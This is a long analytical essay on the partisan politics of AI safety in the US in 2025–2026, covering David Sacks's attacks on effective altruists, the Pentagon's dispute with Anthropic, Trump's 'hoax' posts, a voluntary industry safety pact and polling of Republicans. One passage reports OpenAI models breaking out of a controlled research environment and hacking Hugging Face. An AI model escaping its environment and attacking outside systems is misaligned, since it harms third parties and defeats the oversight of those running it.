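Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks that attacking AI safety advocates carried little political risk because nobody in the Republican Party would defend them. He wrote that there were "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". If Sacks had talked about parents or threatened workers as he talked about effective altruists, powerful Republicans would have turned on him. Sacks's camp also brought in fewer votes than its access to the White House suggested. Leicht noted that religious conservatives bring votes in states Republicans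 need, while software engineers are few and mostly live in California. The tech right therefore did best on subjects voters ignored, and it had good reason to look for enemies outside the party.

The summer's events fit this account fairly well. Leicht observed that the tech right kept its distance from the ten-year ban once the fight became prominent. Sacks then blamed Anthropic, not Hawley, for the state laws. But "no AI safety senators" is a slight exaggeration. Mitt Romney was one until he retired that January, and in 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal again proposed that the government test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Leicht knows about their proposals but doubts that the populists' interest would last if they had to govern.

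Leicht's theory also explains only the choice of target. Sacks may well have believed what he said. Anthropic was an opponent that had worked against the ban and for SB 53, and its hiring of former Biden officials looked to Sacks like proof of a partisan plan. Leicht also lists old quarrels within Silicon Valley and real mistakes by AI safety advocates, including hasty political alliances, as causes. The second seems more important to me, because the sponsors of SB 1047 and the language of Biden's officials had made those alliances easy to see.

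Leicht wanted a deal in which AI safety advocates would accept a national law overriding state AI laws, and the tech right would accept rules on the most dangerous models. He warned the advocates that if they helped drive out the tech right, populists who understood the technology much less well would probably take over.

### Attempts to reach conservatives

Some people in AI safety had decided well before the October quarrel that they needed Republican allies. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, had been talking to Republican lawmakers and their staff for months before Trump won the 2024 election. It described the effort soon afterwards in *Making a conservative case for alignment*.

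The company mainly argued that keeping humanity in charge of its own civilisation is conservative in the most basic sense. Its staff also appealed to competition with China, arguing that an American AI that nobody can control would threaten the United States as much as a Chinese one. They proposed a government research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project rather than asking lawmakers to slow AI down, and argued that a model which reliably does what people want is also a better product.

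They began meetings with technical facts, such as how little engineers know about what happens inside a model, and left policy for later. They reported that lawmakers often became alarmed and suggested remedies themselves, including more money for the AI Safety Institute. These are the company's own impressions of private meetings, and it admitted that it wanted the government to fund the kind of research it did. Still, it gave others sensible advice, which was to have more real conservatives make the case, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be".

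Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who calls himself a conservative, took a much harder line in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including members of the administration. Miller told them that superintelligence, an AI vastly smarter than any human, would probably threaten human survival. Because many people find that threat too remote, he spent most of his speech on what would happen if humanity survived. He said machines would do every job and leave families on welfare. He also said AI tutors would raise children on Bay Area values, artificial lovers would replace husbands and wives, and people would worship a false god.

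Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and said anyone who built it should be treated as a traitor to the nation. He agreed with Sacks that people in the AI industry were mostly secular and left-wing, but while Sacks thought their politics made their warnings suspect, Miller saw it as a reason not to let them build superintelligence.

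A sympathetic reader of the speech asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism (the wish to improve or surpass human beings through technology) or was only telling the audience what it wanted to hear. Miller replied that he was now an agnostic, accepted modest genetic selection, and objected to people who welcomed the replacement of humanity. He also thought, probably rightly, that AI safety researchers had been too dismissive of religion to persuade religious people.

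Religious conservatives had already begun to speak for themselves on AI, and they disagreed. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and did not want it to slow down. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" possible. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought the worry on the right was ultimately about "man's place in the cosmos". On this view, God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. That belief leads to a fear of losing control of AI that does not come from effective altruism.

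Two socially conservative groups, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project, campaigned against the ten-year ban on state AI laws because states were passing laws to protect children. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine, who were suing OpenAI, appeared before Congress after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. Matthew testified that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam to take his own life. The testimony made it much harder for Republicans to argue that states should not regulate chatbots.

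Steinhauser's group campaigns on both children's safety and long-term catastrophe. Parents drawn to it by concern for their children may also hear about catastrophic risks, but a law that keeps children away from chatbots would not stop a model from helping someone make a virus.

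## From the Pentagon dispute to the "hoax" posts, 2026

During 2025 the administration complained mostly about Anthropic's lobbying for state laws. In 2026 the dispute came to involve the military and the courts, and by September President Trump was telling the public that the danger from AI was a hoax.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The department wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Anthropic's model, Claude. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person making the decision. Anthropic's *Statement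 on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) called these two narrow exceptions and said the company supported every other lawful use of AI for national security.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already made the subject political in a January speech at SpaceX, where he said "Department of War AI will not be woke," as Angelo reported in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (2026). In late February he gave Anthropic until Friday of that week to accept the department's terms or lose the contract.

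Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that such uses went beyond what today's technology could "safely and reliably do". Trump then called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth condemned its "defective altruism", according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Trump also wrote that "Leftwing nut jobs" at the company had tried to strong-arm the Pentagon, according to NTD's *Trump Orders Federal Agencies to Cease All Use of Anthropic Tech*.

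Until then, critics of "woke AI" had mostly meant chatbots that drew George Washington as a black man or favoured one party. Anthropic's limits on spying on Americans and on weapons had nothing to do with that. A ban on spying on Americans ought to appeal to many people on the right, and Peter Thiel had called AI communist in 2018 because it would help a central government watch its people. The limit on weapons rested at least partly on engineering concerns. Trump's own officials had raised much the same concern in the AI Action Plan, worrying that the military could not rely on systems whose behaviour was hard to predict.

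Hegseth's argument that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations was stronger than his argument about wokeness. He said the armed forces answer to an elected president, not to technology executives. A company that forbids a lawful use of AI substitutes its own judgment for Congress's, and someone can object to that regardless of its employees' politics. But Hegseth went far beyond the usual response of a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms, which is to find another seller.

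On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. The declaration relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of the designations in March, calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and in August she ruled for Anthropic. She pointed out that a few days before declaring the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed applying the Defense Production Act to it, which would have meant that national security depended on the company. (Biden had based his reporting rule for AI companies on the same act.) The department also kept negotiating afterwards and said the two sides were very close to a deal.

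In September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on the other law, by two votes to one.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation of a product by "any person" |
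| Does Anthropic fit? | No, because it was enforcing contract terms in good faith | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company had "noble intentions". Trump nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

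The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticised the ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It asked whether a logistics contractor that refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection would now count as a supply chain risk too. It also noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use.

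The courts disagreed about whether officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, but neither found that the company's limits were left-wing. If Katsas is right, this was a contract dispute in which officials used insulting language. If Lin is right, the administration carried out the kind of threat that conservatives accused Biden's White House of making against Facebook. It did so in the same month that it settled *Missouri v. Biden*, with three agencies promising not to threaten social media platforms over lawful speech.

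Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

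Outsiders who took sides did not divide neatly into left and right. Anthropic's supporters included Leon Panetta, a CIA director under Obama, and a group of Catholic theologians who said its position conformed with Catholic teaching, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). Trump spent September calling warnings about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world a hoax. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about those threats while backing the Pentagon, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

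### The charge against Humans First

While the lawsuits went on, David Sacks turned his criticism to AI safety's allies on the right. That spring he called Humans First, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, a "censorship power play". He also shared *Built to Deceive*, an essay in which Jordan Schachtel accused effective altruists of infiltrating the right to turn it against AI.

There is some basis for the charge of infiltration. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who had called for a halt to superintelligence at the National Conservatism Conference, belongs to Humans First and is also an effective altruist. After giving an interview to Steve Bannon's *War Room* in September 2025, he told other effective altruists that he had been trying out new arguments and talking points on MAGA conservatives. He asked them, especially any who leaned right, which they found most and least compelling.

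But Miller was hiding very little. He wrote this on a public forum, and he had been calling himself a conservative for years. An infiltrator pretends to hold views he doesn't hold, and the nearest Miller came to this was on religion. He had spoken in the interview of having a "prayer" for AI developers, and another effective altruist warned him that religious viewers might think him insincere, because he had said elsewhere that he did not believe in God. Miller, an agnostic, answered that it was fine even for an atheist to pray in the face of extinction. Some believers will find that answer unconvincing.

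Miller said he was angry at Sacks's misrepresentation and wanted effective altruists to fight back harder against officials who smeared them. Another member of the movement replied that critics kept trying to place it on a political spectrum where it didn't belong, since its members included people who wanted to automate software engineering and people who wanted to pause it. This is a good answer to the idea that the movement is tightly coordinated, but a weaker one to the complaint about its politics, because Miller is one of its few conservatives.

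The infiltration theory also doesn't explain well why so many Republicans distrust AI companies. The governors and legislators who fought the ten-year ban on state AI laws talked mainly about children and states' rights, concerns they did not get from effective altruists. Sacks's word "censorship" is even harder to defend, because Miller wants to stop companies from building a certain kind of machine. That would be an enormous restriction on an industry, but people would still be free to say what they like about it.

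### Two letters about foreign influence

On 21 July, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans sent a letter asking Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026).

The lawmakers relied heavily on two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute. According to their letter, Chinese and Russian state media were attacking American data centres and export controls while their governments invested heavily in AI at home. The lawmakers also named Neville Roy Singham, a tycoon based in China with a network of Marxist and socialist nonprofits, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which the institute described as the network's political arm. They wanted Blanche to find out whether groups were disclosing foreign money properly and whether any should register as foreign agents. Ted Cruz had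 invoked the same foreign-agent law against the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2024.

Unlike Cruz, they did not accuse anyone in AI safety. Gooden's letter does not mention effective altruism, Dustin Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving. The foreign campaign he described and Anthropic, the best-known AI safety company, are on opposite sides of the debate over export controls. Chinese state media oppose American limits on technology exports, while Anthropic has supported limits on selling advanced chips to China.

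In September two committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the Internal Revenue Service to look into China-linked money behind opposition to data centres, including groups linked to Singham. They alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt organisations and social media against American AI infrastructure, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. China may well encourage Americans to oppose data centres, but no published evidence seems to connect Singham's network to the people who fund AI safety.

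Opposing a data centre is also different from fearing an AI catastrophe. People who live near a proposed site tend to worry about their electricity bills and water, which a data centre can affect even if the AI inside it is perfectly obedient. Andy Masley, an effective altruist, is well known for arguing that people greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use. A politician who treats all opposition to the industry as one campaign cannot account for his position.

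### The warnings of September

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident gave AI safety advocates a vivid example to cite, and OpenAI later paused parts of its training for two weeks.

Even so, Sacks and Amodei spent August arguing about regulatory capture, as they had the previous October. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Sacks replied that any regulator would be a "DMV for AI", with models stuck in long approval queues while China went ahead without such constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He said Amodei thought advanced AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

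Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation need not destroy competition, but restaurants do not need billions of dollars' worth of computers, so a costly rule might do more harm to competition in AI. Sacks's remark about centralisation is the tech right's most serious argument. He accepted that AI would be immensely powerful and asked who should hold that power, though Trump soon took a much cruder position.

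In September Jacob Coxon, 27, quit a lucrative job at Anthropic because he believed the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed, said Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%.

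A few days later Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of AI models together and governments to regulate it. Otherwise, he warned, the world risked mass economic disruption, devastating cyber and biological attacks, and losing control of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and nearly 1,400 other employees of leading AI companies supported the idea.

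These people could all be wrong, and several run companies that might benefit from a pause. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a leading company has less to lose if everyone slows down. But Altman and Musk compete with Anthropic, and Musk had by then become one of the largest donors to Republican candidates. Coxon had no obvious commercial motive, since he gave up his job to speak out.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

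Trump first responded during a visit to Ireland, where he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On 14 September he published a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" in one of them and called the idea that AI would take over even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". The same day, he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over", Scribner reported.

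In one post he wrote that the people who warned about AI destroying the world and objected to data centres were the same people who had warned about climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and said the public would soon find out they were working for people who did not have the country's interests at heart. He did not say who those people were. In effect, he extended the accusation about foreign money and data centres to a separate group, people who fear losing control of AI.

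The claim that the people warning about AI are the same people who warned about climate change is largely wrong. Some environmentalists dislike both carbon emissions and data centres, but the September warnings came from people who build AI for a living and want to keep building it, only more slowly. Even where the groups overlap, a conservative could use their record on climate change to decide how far to trust their judgment, but that record is very little evidence about whether AI agents can break into other companies' computers.

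According to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026), Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". It's a fair question, but it does not fit with Sacks's earlier argument that Anthropic wanted rules because it would profit from them. If the rules would bankrupt the companies, regulatory capture cannot be the motive, and sincere fear becomes more likely.

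The administration also had not always acted as though the danger were invented. Kahn reported that in June it moved to temporarily restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Governments usually restrict a technology because of what someone could do with it, though a government might do so only to keep an economic advantage.

Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, according to Stan. Trump offered himself as the alternative to regulation, writing that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT". That would give little reassurance to Republicans thinking about the next Democratic president.

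### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The same week, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reported. Sacks, by then a former AI czar who still advised Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism.

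Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an organised effort to promote AI online that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The following week, a memo against effective altruism began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House had written it.

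The memo accused effective altruism of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". This is a caricature of real beliefs. Many effective altruists think that a foreigner's life matters as much as a citizen's, and some donate to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp. They do not usually rank a shrimp above a child. Most voters of either party would find it bizarre to give to shrimp before giving to a neighbour, but someone who cares even slightly about each shrimp may do so after learning that a small donation would help a huge number of them.

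The memo's account of Anthropic was more substantial. Its writer named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network, and called the ties between them "The Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Both Amodeis reject the label of effective altruist, and they may be sincere. But a critic would understandably care more about who funded and staffed the company than about what its leaders call themselves.

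The writer also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without tying any of them directly to Amodei. These subjects have little to do with whether a model can help someone make a virus, but a reader who opposes abortion would still feel that AI safety was the other side's cause.

In 2023 conservatives accused AI safety of censorship and racial politics, but in September administration officials talked mostly about patriotism and China. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar of Palantir compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The newer accusation of globalism is better supported than that comparison. That same week Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that no country or company could manage the risks of AI alone, and they supported international safeguards. A nationalist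 can reasonably oppose such safeguards, though that doesn't settle whether they are needed.

Forlini reported that critics of the White House campaign called it a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI. Personal dislike also played a part. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that months earlier the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Their sources also said that Trump's allies considered Anthropic full of Biden-era liberals and strange Californians. Scorn also came from a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told them that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

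The attacks made effective altruism famous without obviously shrinking it. By November the New York Post had called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, admitted that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them. He said the movement could explain itself better, and saw the attention as an opportunity because people had become curious.

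### Conservatives who disagreed

Some conservatives rejected the hoax theory within days. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Luke Nicastro, a senior editor at The American Conservative, wrote that the White House had found an "internal boogeyman" in effective altruism and could attribute all doubts about AI to it. He saw good reasons to question a company that was about to sell its shares, especially on technical matters most people can't understand, but he considered it reckless to dismiss the warnings out of hand.

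His main argument, which did not depend on the risk of extinction, was that conservatives want to preserve their values, institutions and present way of life, and that few things threaten to change these faster than AI. On this view, a conservative who wants to let AI companies do as they please is the one who must justify their position. Vance and Sacks would probably answer that losing the AI race to China would change American life even more. That is a serious reply, but it would be a reason to accept the dangers of AI, not to deny them.

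In *The Left Is Right About AI*, another senior editor at the same magazine said it was embarrassing to admit that he agreed with Ezra Klein, a liberal New York Times columnist he usually attacked. Both thought that AI agents were not behaving reliably in a world that increasingly runs on software, and the editor argued that this was an established fact after the Hugging Face attack. He also thought it was a mistake to judge the warnings by whether Amodei was odd or whether the people repeating them had joined in left-wing hysteria before. If AI proved as dangerous as Klein feared, the editor did not want all the solutions to come from the left.

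The magazine's staff agree about immigration and foreign wars but have no common position on AI. Its executive director, Curt Mills, disagrees with both editors. Outside the magazine, Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room* debated the technology investor Joe Lonsdale that month, and Tucker Carlson, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis remained sceptical of the industry.

Bannon and Bernie Sanders appeared together at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in the same week as Trump's posts. Bannon is among Trump's best-known supporters, and he and Sanders wanted different policies. Their alliance more likely shows that distrust of large AI companies has spread across both parties than that either man has converted the other. Still, a Republican who already suspects AI safety of being a left-wing cause might see the presence of Sanders, a socialist, as confirmation.

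Nicastro feared that this would not last. He thought the most likely outcome by 2028 was that the Republican Party would want as much AI as possible and the Democratic Party would be sceptical of it. If he is right, people who keep calling AI safety a progressive cause could help make it one. Republicans who worry about AI would have to choose between that concern and their party, and many would side with their party.

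### Trump's agreement with the companies

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed a safety agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which runs to less than 400 words, the companies promised four layers of checks. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026) set them out:

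- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They also cover cyber, biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to stop their systems from breaking into other systems in unintended ways, which is close to what AI safety researchers mean by keeping control of AI. The commitment goes further than the tasks the Commerce Department gave its testing centre, CAISI, in 2025, which did not mention loss of control. The president had called this danger a hoax just before he signed the document.

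But he had not accepted binding rules. Under the voluntary agreement, the companies choose their own evaluators, need not publish the results and face no stated penalty for breaking it, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Amodei called it "a start", and Musk said the companies would in effect be "grading each other's homework", according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

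Speaker Johnson, who had backed Trump's attack two weeks earlier, attended the meeting and described the result as a joint commitment and a statement of principles. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, objected to self-regulation and asked Congress to require testing and incident reports for the most advanced models. They disagreed about whether to compel the companies. Neither the agreement nor Warner's proposal addressed bias, misinformation or what a chatbot may say about politics.

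The agreement raises the question of regulatory capture in a new form. Six very large companies signed principles that, according to the text, might later be worth turning into law. If Congress copied the agreement without exempting small developers, who might struggle to pay for outside auditors, it would do roughly what Andreessen warned about in 2023. For now the agreement is not binding, so it does not keep any company out of the market.

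### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Transformer judged that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's campaign groups poorly, a conclusion it has reason to like because Coefficient Giving funds Transformer. If AI decided few votes, the result cannot show whether voters believed the "hoax" charge.

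The election gives Public First, the main pro-safety network, a practical reason to court Democrats. While Republicans held power, it had spent more on them than on Democrats, outside one New York primary. If its money now moves toward Democrats, Republicans who suspected it all along will feel vindicated. A shift would prove little on its own, because a group that only wanted a law would do the same. Abandoning Republicans altogether would be stronger evidence of partisanship, since any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

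Democrats will also have to decide what to put in such a bill. They could combine tests for biological weapons with rules on discrimination, as Biden did in his order, and give Republicans a real reason to call it progressive. Or they could write something as narrow as Mitt Romney's 2024 plan, which Republicans could still vote against as too much regulation but would struggle to find anything left-wing in.

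## What Republican voters and state legislators support

Most Republican voters support much of what AI safety groups ask for. In most polls from 2025 and 2026, more than half of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, and in one poll about three-quarters backed government tests of advanced models before release. The questions were mostly about risks and policies, not about effective altruists or AI safety groups, so a Republican could want the tests and still distrust the people who first proposed them.

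### Which party worries more

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but they are now less worried. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned. By June 2026, the figures were 49% and 56%, according to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

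Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but has hardly changed among moderates in either party. This pattern would fit with the most committed partisans following their leaders. However, Pew did the latest survey in June, so Trump's "hoax" posts that September cannot have caused these changes.

In Pew's 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI in daily life, at 50% and 51% (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Pew's figures are among the more reliable ones because it recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, while many pollsters rely on people who sign up online.

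Pew's question covers everything from homework to job losses. In early 2026, Republicans still appeared more worried than average about a risk much closer to AI safety, that AI would eventually take control of humans. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly polled 1,004 registered voters about this risk. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of all voters were extremely or very concerned, compared with 58% of Republicans and 61% of Trump's MAGA supporters.

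By autumn the pattern had apparently reversed. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Part of the reversal may come from the different wording of the two questions, since someone can be very concerned about an outcome and still think it unlikely.

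### Tests, rules and a slowdown

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026. It told them that Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan, according to the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71% of those surveyed preferred mandatory tests, 17% voluntary ones and 12% none.

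Trump's name may have raised the first figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave every respondent the same wording, so its poll can't separate support for testing from support for Trump. To measure the effect of his name, a pollster would have to tell a random half of respondents that the plan was Trump's and the other half only that the government was considering it, then compare the results. The phrase "national security risks" probably raised the figure too.

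The survey in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the argument that regulation may harm innovation, and many Americans found some merit in it. Majorities of Republicans and Democrats still favoured five proposed AI rules then before Congress.

Support for regulation in general varies more from poll to poll. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Columbia Gorge News (2026) reported that in a June poll by The Center Square, a right-leaning news service, only 37% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats said there was too little regulation. The figures for both parties were much lower in the second poll, which suggests that the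 method affected the results and that a single figure is unreliable.

Republicans are more divided about slowing AI down. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted it to continue, while Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). (Public First, the London firm that ran the poll, is not part of the American super PAC network.) But equal shares of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

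More people agree with milder wording than with a measure as drastic as a pause. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and their views did not closely follow party, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

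A December 2025 poll commissioned by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found that voters overall favoured letting states pass their own AI laws by 57% to 24% (*The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge*). That figure does not show what Republicans alone think. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which followed protests from Republican governors, is stronger evidence of their views.

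Republican voters distrust AI companies. Demand Progress, a progressive group, paid for a poll of 2,257 likely voters, which ScheerPost (2025) reported. Among Republicans, 74% said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and only 18% trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority. Most Republican voters seem to conclude that the companies need more rules, whereas Marc Andreessen's suspicion of big companies led him to oppose most regulation.

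### Whom Republicans trust to regulate

Republicans' confidence in the government as a regulator depends partly on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, that share had fallen to 61%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Among Democrats, the share rose from 54% to 74%.

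In January 2026, 57% of MAGA supporters had at least some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026).

This fits the censorship claim rather well. If Republicans fear a regulator would serve progressives, they should fear it less when a Republican appoints the regulator. Some of their support for testing could also disappear under a Democratic president, though a narrowly written law might keep more of that support.

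### How the wording changes the gap

The partisan gap in a poll about "AI safety rules" can depend on which rules people have in mind. Suppose 80% of Democrats want both rules to stop AI from helping terrorists and rules against AI bias, while 70% of Republicans want the first kind and only 35% want the second. The gap would be about 10 points if people think of terrorists and about 45 points if they think of bias. The second result would make AI safety look like a progressive cause, even though opinions on each kind of rule were the same in both cases.

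The numbers in that example are invented, but real polls show the same effect:

| Question (2026) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| There should be rules for using AI in politics | 79% | 77% |
| Protecting the public interest should be the priority in AI policy | 77% | 83% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 55% | 68% |
| High risk of human extinction | 24% | 40% |
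| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation | about 40% | about 60% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 36% | 66% |

The same people answered the ABC poll's three questions, and the gaps were 13 points on decisions, 16 on extinction and 30 on inequality, a traditional concern of the left. The questions about the public interest and other countries also came from a single poll, which Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) described. Republicans wanted regulation, but most did not want to coordinate it with other countries, which helps explain why Trump's allies accused effective altruists of globalism.

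Scripps News' *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) reports the question about AI in politics, from a survey of 1,000 registered voters around the end of September. The question is in substance about misinformation, since many respondents had mistaken AI-made political ads for real footage, but Republicans and Democrats agreed. Respondents probably imagined a fake video of a candidate. If the question had used the word "misinformation", more Republicans might have imagined a federal official deleting their posts.

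In an Associated Press poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, most people in both parties thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Democrats cared more than Republicans about harm to the environment, while Republicans cared more about growth and competition with China.

### Whether the "hoax" posts moved Republicans

In posts on 14 September 2026, Trump blamed the AI "hoax" on "Radical Left Dumocrats", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. Because he had linked fear of AI to Democrats, Republicans who took their opinions from him should have become less worried about it.

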